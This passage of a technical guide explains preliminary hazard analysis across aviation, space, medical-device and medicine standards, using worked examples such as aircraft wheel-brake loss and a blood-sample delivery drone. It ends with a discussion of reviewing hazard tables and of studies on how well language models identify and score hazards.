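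The first four assessments together serve as a preliminary hazard analysis. The functional hazard assessments identify the hazards and classify their severity, and the preliminary safety assessments derive design requirements from them. A manager who requests only the functional hazard assessment will get a list of hazards without the requirements needed to control them.

Revision A mostly renamed work that engineers already did. According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, it split a single functional hazard assessment into aircraft and system versions, and added the two aircraft-level safety assessments. But engineers using the 1996 edition already assessed functions at both levels, and ARP4754A, the previous edition of the companion guide, already required a preliminary aircraft safety assessment, according to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*. The main improvement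 is that Revision A describes how to do this assessment. It also introduced model-based safety analysis, in which engineers derive the failure analysis from a model of the system.

Starting from functions leaves some gaps. ARP4761A leaves security threats and aircraft already in service to separate documents. The FAA wants manufacturers to look separately for equipment that is dangerous in itself, such as pressure bottles, and to consider ground crew. But its rule doesn't apply to storage or workshop maintenance, so H2, the battery fire in the hospital storeroom, would probably fall outside the certification analysis.

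The name can also mislead people who work in more than one industry. The generic functional hazard assessment that Shefa and Topcu describe scores the likelihood of each causal scenario, which makes it much closer to Task 202. A contract should specify the version required.

### Severity sets the target

The current American figures are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aircraft.

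| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
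| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The development assurance level sets how thoroughly engineers must check requirements, design and implementation for mistakes. The military's level of rigour for software has much the same purpose.

With the military matrix, the team estimates both severity and likelihood to get a risk level. Here the team classifies only the severity, and the table gives the likelihood to design for. This works better at the concept stage, when engineers can usually say what losing the brakes would do but have no failure data because the brakes haven't been built. It also removes the temptation to lower a score by guessing a smaller likelihood. The team still has an incentive to understate the severity, because classifying a condition as Hazardous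 instead of Catastrophic allows a probability a hundred times higher.

The FAA describes these classes and probabilities as harmonised with those of its European counterpart, EASA. EASA has had the corresponding requirements since October 2003, according to an extract from the American rule on a NIST page. The FAA added the Hazardous class only in August 2024, when it published *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Its 1982 guidance had three classes, and the middle one covered both Major and Hazardous, so a function labelled "essential" in an old American analysis could belong in either class.

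A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable, and the design must also ensure that no single failure can cause one, however improbable that failure is. The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure. If a failure has happened on similar aircraft, the FAA won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as proof that it is extremely improbable.

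### Loss of wheel braking, worked through

Suppose an airliner lands, none of its wheel brakes work, and the pilots have had no warning. It runs off the end of the runway at 60 knots.

To classify this, the team needs to know how bad it is to leave a runway at that speed, and the authorities disagreed about that for years. FAA policy treated an uncontrolled runway excursion as Catastrophic from about 30 knots and Hazardous below that, while EASA used its own speed scale. In November 2024 the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities published a shared method in CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification*. It also uses speed, and defines an excursion as beginning when any landing gear leaves the runway.

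Aviation standards don't require manufacturers to consider what lies beyond the runway, because studying every airport would be impractical. An overrun therefore gets the same classification whether the runway ends at a sea wall or a flat field. This is crude, but it prevents manufacturers from arguing for a lower classification because most airports have plenty of grass beyond the runway.

At 60 knots the condition is Catastrophic under the FAA's 30-knot policy. The design must therefore keep the condition's probability to one in a billion per flight hour and ensure that no single failure can cause it. The braking function starts at development assurance level A.

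Now suppose a warning appears while the aircraft is still in the air. The pilots choose a longer runway and leave the end of it at 20 knots, which makes the condition Hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. The two limits together also set a target for the warning. If the brakes fail once in 10 million flight hours, the warning may fail to appear in no more than 1 of 100 of those cases:

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

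This works only if the brakes and the warning fail independently. Even with the warning, the brakes stay at level A, because engineers base the level on a function's worst failure condition.

To meet the limit of one in a billion, the designers might use two brake channels, each of which fails on 1 landing in 30,000. If the channels are independent, both fail on about 1 landing in 900 million, which is close enough because the FAA may accept up to three times the limit for catastrophic conditions. But if a leak disables both channels on 1 landing in 100 million, the total is about ten times the limit. The leak would break the single-failure rule even if it were rarer.

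For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit of 1 in a billion to each flight, so a manufacturer can't meet it by averaging the probability over flight hours. A failure with a probability of 5 in a billion per landing is still too likely on a five-hour flight, even though it averages 1 in a billion per hour. This is stricter than MIL-STD-882E, which lets a programme choose the exposure it uses to calculate probability.

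There is one exception for brakes. A separate rule ensures that a single failure in the brake system no more than doubles the stopping distance, so the manufacturer needn't analyse that effect again. The general rule still applies if the same failure also affects something else, such as the spoilers that help slow the aircraft.

Wheel brakes are the aviation industry's standard teaching example, and critics have used them too. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* quotes an MIT report that applied STPA to the example from the 1996 guidelines and found hazards the original had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. In a reply on the same mailing list, Ladkin (2014) said that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but he was wary of generalising from it. His caution seems right, because a printed example has to be short and a manufacturer's real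 analysis would go further. The omissions are still a good reason to use STPA on a braking system with a lot of software.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures together. Checking the sum of every catastrophic condition was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

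1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 catastrophic conditions per aircraft was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the original total probability and still pass. The FAA says the values aren't accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It credits much of that safety to designs that survive single failures, so the service record doesn't show that one in a billion is the right number.

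A manufacturer can't directly test for a failure rate of one per billion flight hours. It would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure to show that rate with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three used in scoring H1. Instead, it has to estimate the rate from the failure rates of parts.

### The blood-sample aircraft under the same logic

These rules are for large aircraft and don't apply to a 12 kg drone, but H1, loss of lift over people, can still illustrate how they work. Its likely result is one dead pedestrian. That is Catastrophic in the military table but Hazardous under these rules, which require at least two deaths for Catastrophic. The limit on H1's probability would be one in 10 million per flight hour.

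Whether H1 meets it depends on which event the team counts.

| Event counted | Rate per 10 million flight hours | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss of lift | 1,000 | 1,000 times too high |
| A fall without a working parachute | 50 | 50 times too high |
| A death, with no parachute fitted | 5 | 5 times too high |
| A death, with a parachute that works in 95 percent of falls | 0.25 | A quarter of the limit |

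The third and fourth rows include credit for the streets being mostly empty. The authorities give no such credit for empty grass beyond a runway, so a strict regulator might insist on the second row. A supplier who compares a death rate with a limit meant for failures could make an unsafe aircraft look compliant.

Safety assessments for aircraft that fall between drones and airliners also start with the aircraft's functions. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* uses a functional hazard assessment to classify failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness says EASA plans to apply the full one-in-a-billion target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

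### Air traffic and other operational changes

Suppose the air ambulance operator moves its approach path so that it crosses the drone's route. Both aircraft work perfectly, and they meet at the same height. A functional hazard assessment of either aircraft could easily miss this, because no function has failed.

Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, distinguish operational safety analysis from the analysis done for certification and call the two complementary. One incident report they reproduce describes icing, darkness, a failed flight control computer and a communication breakdown occurring together. The certification analysis should cover the failed computer, but someone also has to consider all four together.

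The FAA uses a risk matrix for operational changes. Under its safety risk management policy, Order 8040.4, a team describes the change, identifies the hazards, scores the severity and likelihood of their effects, and looks up the risk in the matrix. A matrix suits these changes because the FAA can't set a design target for air traffic as it can for a brake. Controllers, pilots and weather all affect the likelihood, and years of traffic records may help a team estimate it. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also requires more certificate holders, and commercial air tour operators, to run a safety management system, which includes looking for hazards in their own operations.

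People who move between the two methods need to check the definitions. In the FAA's 2010 definitions for airports, which the National Academies reprint, Hazardous covers severe damage to an aircraft or serious injury, while in certification it can include a few deaths. The airport definitions also refer to events that occur once in 30 years, with a note that occurrence is "defined per movement", meaning a take-off or landing. Once in 30 years is 1 in 15 million movements at an airport with 500,000 movements a year, but 1 in 600,000 at one with 20,000, so a team has to decide whether it is scoring likelihood over time or per movement.

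### Hazard analysis in space projects

Space agencies tie hazard analysis to the phases of a project. The safety standard ECSS-Q-ST-40, from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, places a preliminary hazard analysis in phase 0, when engineers are still comparing mission concepts. They refine the analysis during feasibility studies and preliminary design (phases A and B), and verify the hazard controls during detailed design, production and testing (C and D). During operation and disposal (E and F), they must consider the hazards of any changes.

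NASA uses similar phases, from concept studies to closeout. For equipment going to the International Space Station, a safety panel also examines hazard reports at three main reviews.

| Review | Usual timing | What the hazard reports need |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Preliminary design review | Hazards, causes and proposed controls |
| Phase II | Critical design review | How the design provides each control, and how to verify it |
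| Phase III | Before delivery for launch | Results of the verification |

The first set of reports serves as a preliminary hazard analysis. Severity then determines a design requirement, much as in aviation, but NASA usually bases the requirement for the station on a number of failures instead of a calculated probability. A critical hazard must stay under control after any one failure or operator error, and a catastrophic one after any two. A drone whose rotors and parachute depend on the same battery would not meet even the one-failure requirement. This rule suits one-off equipment with no failure history, although it treats very likely and very unlikely failures alike.

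Space projects separately manage risks to cost, schedule and performance. ISO's standard *Space systems — Programme management — Risk management* (2025) covers this work in every phase and for every supplier. The work often uses a matrix that looks just like the hazard matrix, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Two matrices that measure different things

NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017), also known as S3001, apply to the NASA programme that independently checks mission software. They use a five-by-five matrix with likelihood levels in steps of 20 percentage points. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, print these levels next to those of MIL-STD-882E, with A beside 5, B beside 4 and so on. They don't claim that the levels are equivalent, but a reader could easily use the table to convert scores.

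The result would be badly wrong. Here are some probabilities on both scales, using the military standard's example numbers and assuming the same exposure for both.

| Probability | MIL-STD-882E | S3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | A Frequent | 5 Near certainty |
| 50 percent | A Frequent | 3 Likely |
| 15 percent | A Frequent | 1 Not likely |
| 2 percent | B Probable | 1 Not likely |
| 0.25 percent (H1 without a parachute) | C Occasional | 1 Not likely |
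| 0.0125 percent (H1 with a parachute) | D Remote | 1 Not likely |

The lowest NASA level includes everything from Improbable to the bottom of Frequent. If somebody converted H1's C to the 3 printed beside it, the log would show a 40 to 60 percent chance that an aircraft kills someone in its life, at least 160 times the team's estimate. The opposite mistake is worse, because a 15 percent chance of killing someone would get the lowest score on the NASA scale, the same score as events that will almost certainly never happen.

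S3001's likelihood steps are sensible for their purpose. A manager judging whether a test report will be late can probably tell a 30 percent chance from a 70 percent one, and doesn't need to identify a one-in-a-million chance. The consequence score is the highest of four scores, for safety, performance, schedule and cost, so a serious delay and a serious injury can fall in the same cell.

Under the guidelines, when the software checkers find a risk to the spacecraft itself, they score it by the spacecraft project's own criteria rather than this scale. Other parts of NASA have their own scales, as NASA (2024) notes in slides from its Goddard Space Flight Center. Calling this one "the NASA matrix" would therefore be a mistake.

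The two systems also differ in what can be recorded. In S3001, each risk has to start from a condition that is "factually true and supported by objective evidence", whereas a hazard in MIL-STD-882E can be a potential condition. If vibration tests had already loosened the drone's battery connector, it could go into either record, but if the team only suspected a problem from a sketch, the connector would belong in the hazard table and wouldn't pass NASA's review. Goddard projects also generally don't track "baseline" risks, the normal risks of building a product, which experienced developers handle through standard processes. A team that used a project risk register as its hazard log could therefore lose many of its early hazards.

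## Meeting medical device and medicine standards

The aircraft's hazard table still lacks a row for H4, the spoiled blood sample. Suppose the sample box sits on a sunny landing pad for two hours. Blood cells in a warm tube can take up potassium, so the laboratory may measure a normal level in a patient whose real level is dangerously high. The patient then goes untreated and could have a cardiac arrest. Medical standards suit this hazard better than the defence and aviation ones, because medical equipment often injures people through a wrong result or dose.

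The main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices is ISO 14971:2019. It wouldn't apply to the aircraft, because carrying blood doesn't make it a medical device. But if a supplier sells the sample box as a laboratory accessory, with a thermometer and software that shows staff whether a sample is still fit to test, the supplier would normally follow ISO 14971.

### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

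In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm is the resulting injury or damage.

| Term in ISO 14971 | H4: Spoiled blood sample | Nearest row in the aircraft's table |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrong potassium result | Hazardous element |
| Hazardous situation | A doctor relies on the result | Hazard |
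| Harm | Cardiac arrest | Effect |

ISO 14971 therefore uses the word "hazard" differently from the US military. Fuel itself would count as a hazard under ISO 14971, while the US military's example of a hazard is fuel in an undesired location. Someone who copies entries from a defence hazard log into a medical risk file by matching column names will put many of them in the wrong column.

The medical definition of a hazard, a "potential source of harm", is also loose. In *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, Masci describes a drug pump that silently ignores some of a nurse's keystrokes. The nurse programs the wrong dose, the pump delivers too much of the drug, and the patient is hurt. Almost any of these events could fit the definition. Masci calls the overdose the hazard, the wrong programming its primary cause, and the ignored keystrokes the root cause. Masci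 used the 2007 edition, but the 2019 edition defines hazard the same way.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Risk in ISO 14971 is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as in the military standard. But ISO 14971 doesn't require a risk matrix or set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's top management writes a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. The manufacturer then puts the criteria for each device in that device's risk management plan.

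This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers both sticking plasters and heart valves, but it also lets the company selling the device decide how much risk its customers should bear. A military supplier needs formal approval to change the risk matrix, while a medical device manufacturer can design its own. Writing the criteria before scoring any hazards makes it harder to adjust them until the product passes. Regulators can also challenge the criteria, and European law limits them further.

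### Where preliminary hazard analysis fits

ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020), the companion guidance to ISO 14971, has an annex on techniques that support risk analysis. DIN, the German standards body, lists six in its table of contents for the document: preliminary hazard analysis, fault trees, event trees, FMEA, hazard and operability studies, and hazard analysis and critical control points, which sets limits at the most important steps of a process. The annex is informative, so a manufacturer can comply with ISO 14971 without doing a preliminary hazard analysis.

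However, a preliminary hazard analysis alone would not be enough. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the standard requires over a device's life, and an early hazard table covers only part of it.

| ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to | What an early hazard table for the box provides |
|---|---|
| Identify hazards and hazardous situations | A first list, based on a sketch |
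| Estimate and evaluate the risks | Rough scores |
| Select controls and verify them | Proposals, with nothing built to test |
| Assess the risk that remains | A target |
| Use information from production and from devices in use | Nothing yet |

The supplier can still keep its early table as the first document in its risk file, provided someone updates or replaces it as the design develops.

### Splitting likelihood in two

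The medical guidance divides the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

For H4, suppose the aircraft carry 20,000 samples a year. One sample in 10,000 gets warm and produces a wrong result that a doctor relies on, and one in 200 of those results leads to a cardiac arrest. The probability of a cardiac arrest is

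1/10,000 × 1/200 = 1/2,000,000 per sample

or 0.01 a year. P2 depends on the harm. If half of the wrong results lead only to an unnecessary second blood test, then P2 for that harm is ½, and the hospitals should expect about one a year.

The score for H1, loss of lift over people, already had this structure. If the hazardous situation is a person in the path of a falling aircraft, P1 is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million per flight hour, and P2 is the 50 percent chance that the person dies.

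The split lets people with different expertise estimate each part. Engineers can measure how often the box overheats, but only doctors can say what happens to a patient with a false potassium result. The split also separates controls by the part they lower. A sunshade over the landing pad lowers P1, while recording the heart's rhythm in patients at risk lowers P2, because a doctor may then notice the problem despite the blood test. A rule to repeat any surprising result would do little, since the false result looks normal.

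The split between P1 and P2 is only useful if everyone agrees on where the hazardous situation begins. Another analyst might say that it begins when a warm tube reaches the laboratory. If that happens to one sample in 1,000, and a tenth of those lead a doctor to rely on a wrong result, P1 becomes 1/1,000 and P2 becomes 1/2,000, but their product is the same. A team that takes P1 from the second analyst and P2 from the first gets 1/200,000, which is ten times too high, while the opposite combination gives a result ten times too low.

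### When nobody can estimate the likelihood of a software fault

Suppose the box's software averages the temperature over the whole journey, so a long, cool night in storage hides two hot hours. As with H3, the wrong altitude command, nobody can say how likely such a mistake is to remain in the software at release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written that comprehensively testing a whole system's software was beyond the state of the art except for the simplest systems, and that modern infusion pumps may contain more than 100,000 lines of code.

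If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. The companion guidance treats software faults as a typical case. The manufacturer can judge the risk by severity alone, or set the probability of the fault to 1 and estimate only the rest of the chain, as in the score for H3. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, the manufacturer also assumes that the software will fail when assigning its safety class. This class determines how much development work the software needs, much like the military's criticality index.

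Under this assumption, the analysis can't count on the box's software to reduce risk. Suppose the supplier expects the software to catch 95 of every 100 spoiled samples, which would reduce cardiac arrests from 0.01 to 0.0005 a year. With the fault assumed present, the estimate returns to 0.01. A cheap label that changes colour in the heat doesn't depend on the software. If laboratory staff notice the change nine times out of ten, the estimate is 0.001 even when the software fails.

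A probability of 1 is a planning assumption, so the supplier shouldn't quote it as the software's failure rate. It is very pessimistic for software that works, but it encourages designers to add a safeguard outside the software. It also prevents a team from making a serious risk look small by guessing that a bug is unlikely.

### The generic insulin pump

The best-known published example in this field is *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (2010) by Zhang, Jones and Jetley, which came out of the FDA's research on medical software. An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin of a person with diabetes. The three researchers analysed a highly abstract model of a pump rather than one company's product. They collected hazards from manufacturers, pump users, clinicians, standards, the FDA's adverse event reports and workshops, and put the results in tables so that others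 could discuss them.

They needed all those sources because the adverse event reports were poor. Between 2006 and 2009 the FDA received 16,849 reports associated with insulin pumps, including 310 deaths, according to MDedge's *News From the FDA*. Most didn't describe the problem with the pump. The most common entry for the device problem was "unknown", at 20 percent, followed by "replace", at 9 percent, which describes the response rather than the fault. A team could use these reports to confirm that a hazard was real, but not to estimate P1 or P2.

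The analysis had five categories of hazardous situation: therapeutic, energetic, chemical or biological, mechanical, and environmental. The therapeutic category includes too much or too little insulin. Some of the causes the FDA has published for infusion pumps in general are ordinary. In FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a user enters 10 millilitres an hour and the pump registers 100 because it reads one keystroke as several. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, lists further causes from the agency's guidance, including badly primed tubing, drug particles forming in the delivery path, a broken reservoir and a pump placed lower than the infusion site.

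In *Generic safety requirements for developing safe insulin pump software* (2011), Zhang, Jetley and colleagues called the earlier work a preliminary hazard analysis and wrote software requirements to address its hazards. Where the right value depends on the pump or on clinical practice, they left a parameter for the manufacturer to fill in. In *An Event-B Approach to Timing Issues* (2012), Xu and Maibaum used the generic pump to model mathematically whether insulin arrives at the right times.

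Masci's analysis is from the same family of generic pump projects and covers only the software for entering numbers. It lists 53 potential design errors, many with a key sequence that anyone can try on a real pump. For example, if a field accepts only whole numbers, a pump might ignore the decimal point in 100.1 and register 1001. Another pump might show "VTBI 9 mL" (volume to be infused), which a tired nurse could read as 19 mL because the I looks like a 1. The analysis could be this specific because the pump's user interface already had an outline design.

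The generic work also had limits as a safety reference. The University of Pennsylvania hosts a similar analysis for pumps that deliver painkillers, but it does not claim that the analysis is complete or correct, and it tells manufacturers to verify and validate their own products.

Gao, Wen and colleagues provide a partial check on the categories in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (2019). They studied 70 infusion pump recalls between 2001 and 2017, all in the FDA's most serious class, and found that inaccurate dosing was an important source of risk. They count material as energy, so their finding that "energy hazard" was the main form of hazard doesn't necessarily contradict the emphasis on dosing or show that shocks and burns were the main problem. They also count software failures as component failures, so their finding that component failure was the main direct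 cause doesn't mean that software rarely mattered. Recall data can't provide a failure rate because they don't show how many pumps worked properly.

### Medicines under ICH Q9(R1)

The main guideline on quality risk for medicines is Q9(R1), which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry, endorsed in January 2023. FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023) is the American edition and isn't legally binding. The European Commission (2023) publishes the same guideline, including its section on preliminary hazard analysis.

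The guideline's version of preliminary hazard analysis has much the same steps as Task 202 in the military standard. The team identifies how the unwanted event could happen, judges the possible damage to health, ranks the hazard by severity and likelihood, and identifies possible remedies.

Suppose the aircraft carries vaccines on its return flight, packed against ice packs. Some vaccines lose their potency if they freeze, and a frozen dose may look normal after it thaws. The team could follow the order the guideline suggests, starting with the hazards of injected medicines, then those of vaccines, then those of this particular vaccine. The remedies might include insulation between the vials and the ice packs.

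The guideline defines harm to include damage to health from a product's loss of quality or availability. If the aircraft drops the vaccines in the river and the clinic has no others, the missed doses count as harm, which a team looking only for injuries from the crash would overlook.

As in defence work, ICH expects teams to use the method mostly early in a project, before further studies. It also considers the method useful for analysing existing systems, and for ranking hazards when circumstances rule out a more extensive technique. Teams could use the ranking provision as an excuse to do less, but elsewhere the guideline rules out citing a lack of resources to justify a less formal process. It also calls for more formality when a decision is more uncertain, important or complex. The two passages are consistent if "circumstances" means something like missing data or an urgent shortage,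 not a small budget.

The guideline also warns that poorly designed scoring scales make results more subjective. It does not prescribe a matrix, so a drug company has much the same freedom as a device manufacturer to choose its own.

### The law on medical devices

The American rules changed on 2 February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the new rule incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device manufacturers' quality systems, and specifically requires risk management. An FDA spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition* said that the old regulation explicitly mentioned risk in a clause on design, but that the agency had traditionally expected risk management throughout a company's quality system, so well-run manufacturers may not have had to change much.

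The new rule doesn't make ISO 14971 compulsory, because it incorporates only ISO 13485 and a set of definitions from another standard. But ISO notes that manufacturers can meet some of ISO 13485's requirements by applying ISO 14971, which makes it the natural choice. ISO 13485 also requires design inputs to include the results of risk management, so the controls from a preliminary hazard analysis belong there. Devices in clinical investigations must meet the design requirements too, so a company can't wait until after its trial to start meeting them.

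On the same day, the FDA replaced its old inspection technique with a new programme released three days earlier, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). *FDA Town Hall* (2026), an attendee's notes on an agency briefing in January, reports that the FDA considers risk management an important part of design control and expects design reviewers to make independent decisions.

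In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 has applied to medical devices since May 2021, and Regulation 2017/746 has applied to laboratory test devices and their accessories since May 2022. The sample box would probably come under the second. Both require manufacturers to maintain a risk management system throughout the device's life and to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The box supplier therefore can't stop reducing the risk from H4 once it meets the supplier's own criteria for acceptable risk. It should add the colour-changing label if the label costs little and causes no new problems.

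Many older devices can stay on the European market under transitional rules that end between 2027 and 2029, depending on the type of device. The European Commission proposed simplifying both regulations in December 2025, so manufacturers should check for amendments before relying on a clause or date. Cost is one argument for simplification. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a survey by German business associations in which 91 percent of respondents named certification costs as a reason for discontinuing products in the EU. The associations represent the companies that pay those costs, but discontinuing a device can also harm patients if nothing replaces it.

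The guidance on ISO 14971, ISO/TR 24971, has been more stable. Singapore confirmed its identical edition without changes in 2025, according to the catalogue entry *TR ISO/TR 24971:2020(2025)* in the Singapore Standards eShop.

### Devices that use machine learning

In 2023, AAMI, the American medical instrumentation association, and BSI, the British standards body, published voluntary joint guidance on machine learning, numbered 34971. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds hazards specific to machine learning, such as biased training data and users who trust the output too much. ISO was still preparing an international counterpart, ISO/TS 24971-2, in 2025, so a manufacturer should check whether it has been published before citing the 2023 document.

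Suppose the box supplier replaces its temperature limit with a model that predicts from the whole journey whether a sample is still usable. The model's error rate is easy to measure, unlike the probability of an ordinary software fault. In a test on adult blood, the model might miss 5 of every 100 spoiled samples. The supplier could use that figure for P1, but it would be wrong for newborns if the model misses 40 of every 100 spoiled samples of their blood. The preliminary analysis should therefore list the patient groups whose blood the box will carry, before anyone collects the training data.

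Reports from devices in use can reveal a gap like this. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, who mainly study the use of language models to help draft risk files, describe the TruDi system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are. After the manufacturer added AI-supported functions, users reported wrong locations and injuries to patients, but the reports didn't identify AI as the cause. The manufacturer of such a device would still have to reopen the row for wrong locations, because ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to review new safety information whatever the cause.

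## Reviewing a finished analysis, including one drafted by a language model

Suppose the hospitals ask an engineer from outside the team to review the hazard table for the blood-sample aircraft. The table has 36 rows, and most look sensible. The reviewer can find mistakes in the rows by reading them, but can't find missing hazards that way.

A reviewer who reads the team's table first will tend to think of the hazards already in it, so they should start with only the description of the aircraft and its route. They can spend an hour listing hazards from that description and then compare their list with the team's.

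The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much the team missed. Suppose the reviewer lists 12 hazards and the team already has nine of them, or 75 percent. If the team found the same share of all the hazards, the total is

36 ÷ 0.75 = 48

The two lists together contain 39 hazards, so about nine would be on neither. This figure is rough, since one more or one fewer match would change the estimated total to 43 or 54. It is probably also too low, because both lists will include the obvious hazards and both may lack the obscure ones.

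### Checking the table

The reviewer can check the boundary and modes by listing the modes down one side of a page and noting which rows belong to each. For the aircraft, the team's modes include recovering a wreck with blood on board, but no row covers it. A passer-by could pick up a crashed aircraft and touch a damaged battery or a broken sample tube. This becomes H5, contact with a wreck, and suggests requiring a sample box that stays shut in a crash.

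Next, the reviewer reads each row as a sentence, from cause to harm. "A software error causes loss of control and injury" fails because it omits the wrong command and the reason anyone was in the way. It also helps to work backwards, for example by asking how a patient might get the wrong treatment and looking for rows that end there.

The reviewer should then rescore every row in the top two severity categories, plus a random sample of the others, without looking at the original scores. If three of 24 lower-severity rows have the wrong score, a random sample of eight has a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12 has an 89 percent chance. If the sample contains a mistake, the reviewer should check the rest. When two people's scores differ, they should first find out whether they scored the same outcome over the same exposure.

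The reviewer should look more closely at rows whose only control is training, a sign or a procedure. If the only control for H2, the charging fire, is a rule to set aside batteries after a hard landing, the reviewer should ask what happens when nobody tells the technician about the landing. If smoke could reach a ward, the row also needs an engineered control.

Finally, every requirement needs a test or another check that it can fail. A tester can check "The charger must cut the current within two seconds of any cell reaching 60 °C" by heating a cell and timing the cut-off, but has no way to check "The charger must be safe." The reviewer should also trace the tests back to the hazards. A test that matches no recorded hazard may be left over from an old design, or it may address a hazard that someone knew about but never recorded.

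Some signs of a poor analysis are visible before any of this work:

- the causes are "human error" or "software fault", with no further detail
- nearly every row has the same score, or every risk becomes acceptable once the controls are in place
- all the hazards arise in normal operation
- the controls only describe features the design already had
- the team never dismissed a hazard and gave a reason
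- the report doesn't list the participants or the version of the design
- the design has changed since the last update to the table.

### What human analysts miss

There is little direct evidence on how many hazards a preliminary hazard analysis misses, partly because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Most of the evidence comes from related methods.

In the European ASSURANCE project, around 2000, seven teams each did a full quantitative assessment of the same real ammonia storage plant. They largely agreed on which accidents were the most dangerous, but their estimates of how often those accidents would happen differed widely. A team with only a sketch has less information, so its likelihood scores probably deserve even less trust.

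Experts can also miss hazards that turn up in a later search. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, developed software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), experts had listed 68 possible failures for a single type of treatment and 290 in a broader analysis. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used the same method with the help of language models and found 79 more. Most were minor. Experts gave them an average risk number of 36 on a scale that goes up to 1,000, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk. The most serious, which scored 360, was that staff skip the manual checks because they assume the software has already done them. No team repeated the search without a language model, so it is unclear how many of the 79 failures a second search alone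 would have found.

The closest study to preliminary hazard analysis comes from computer security. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis*, Esposito and Palagiano (2024) applied the method's principles to 141 excerpts from an Italian security company's past analyses. Seven experts read about 40 of the excerpts and decided whether each contained a security risk, contained none, or needed more information. Their accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 percent, with a median of 80.

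Esposito and Palagiano conclude that experience makes a difference because the expert with 45 years of it got everything right, but the other six experts don't fit that pattern. Someone with three years of experience scored 80 percent, the same as someone with 35 years, and someone with 26 years scored 65. The published table also wrongly lists nine mistakes for the expert with 60 percent accuracy, who must have made about 16. The study is also limited because the experts only had to recognise a risk in a passage of text, which is easier than thinking of a hazard that nobody has written down.

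Agreement can look much higher when people review existing work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 3,000 cases in real automotive hazard analyses, which, like preliminary hazard analyses, are done at the concept stage. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 percent of the entries before a senior colleague settled the rest. But they had trained together on the definitions and were checking existing entries.

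A raw percentage also includes agreement by chance. Suppose 80 percent of cases belong to one class, and two people each assign that class at random 80 percent of the time. They will agree on

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68 percent of cases, without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining agreement people achieve. In this example, 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect. A reviewer who compares two sets of scores should calculate kappa as well as the percentage, especially if most rows have the same rating.

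### What language models do well and badly

Language models are generally better at suggesting hazards than at scoring them. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) had ChatGPT analyse six consumer products, including hammers and fire extinguishers. Thirteen product safety experts then made 24 assessments of the results, covering five of the products. They rated the completeness of the list of failures as good or better in 79 percent of the assessments, but rated the likelihood scores as poor or fair in about 70 percent of cases.

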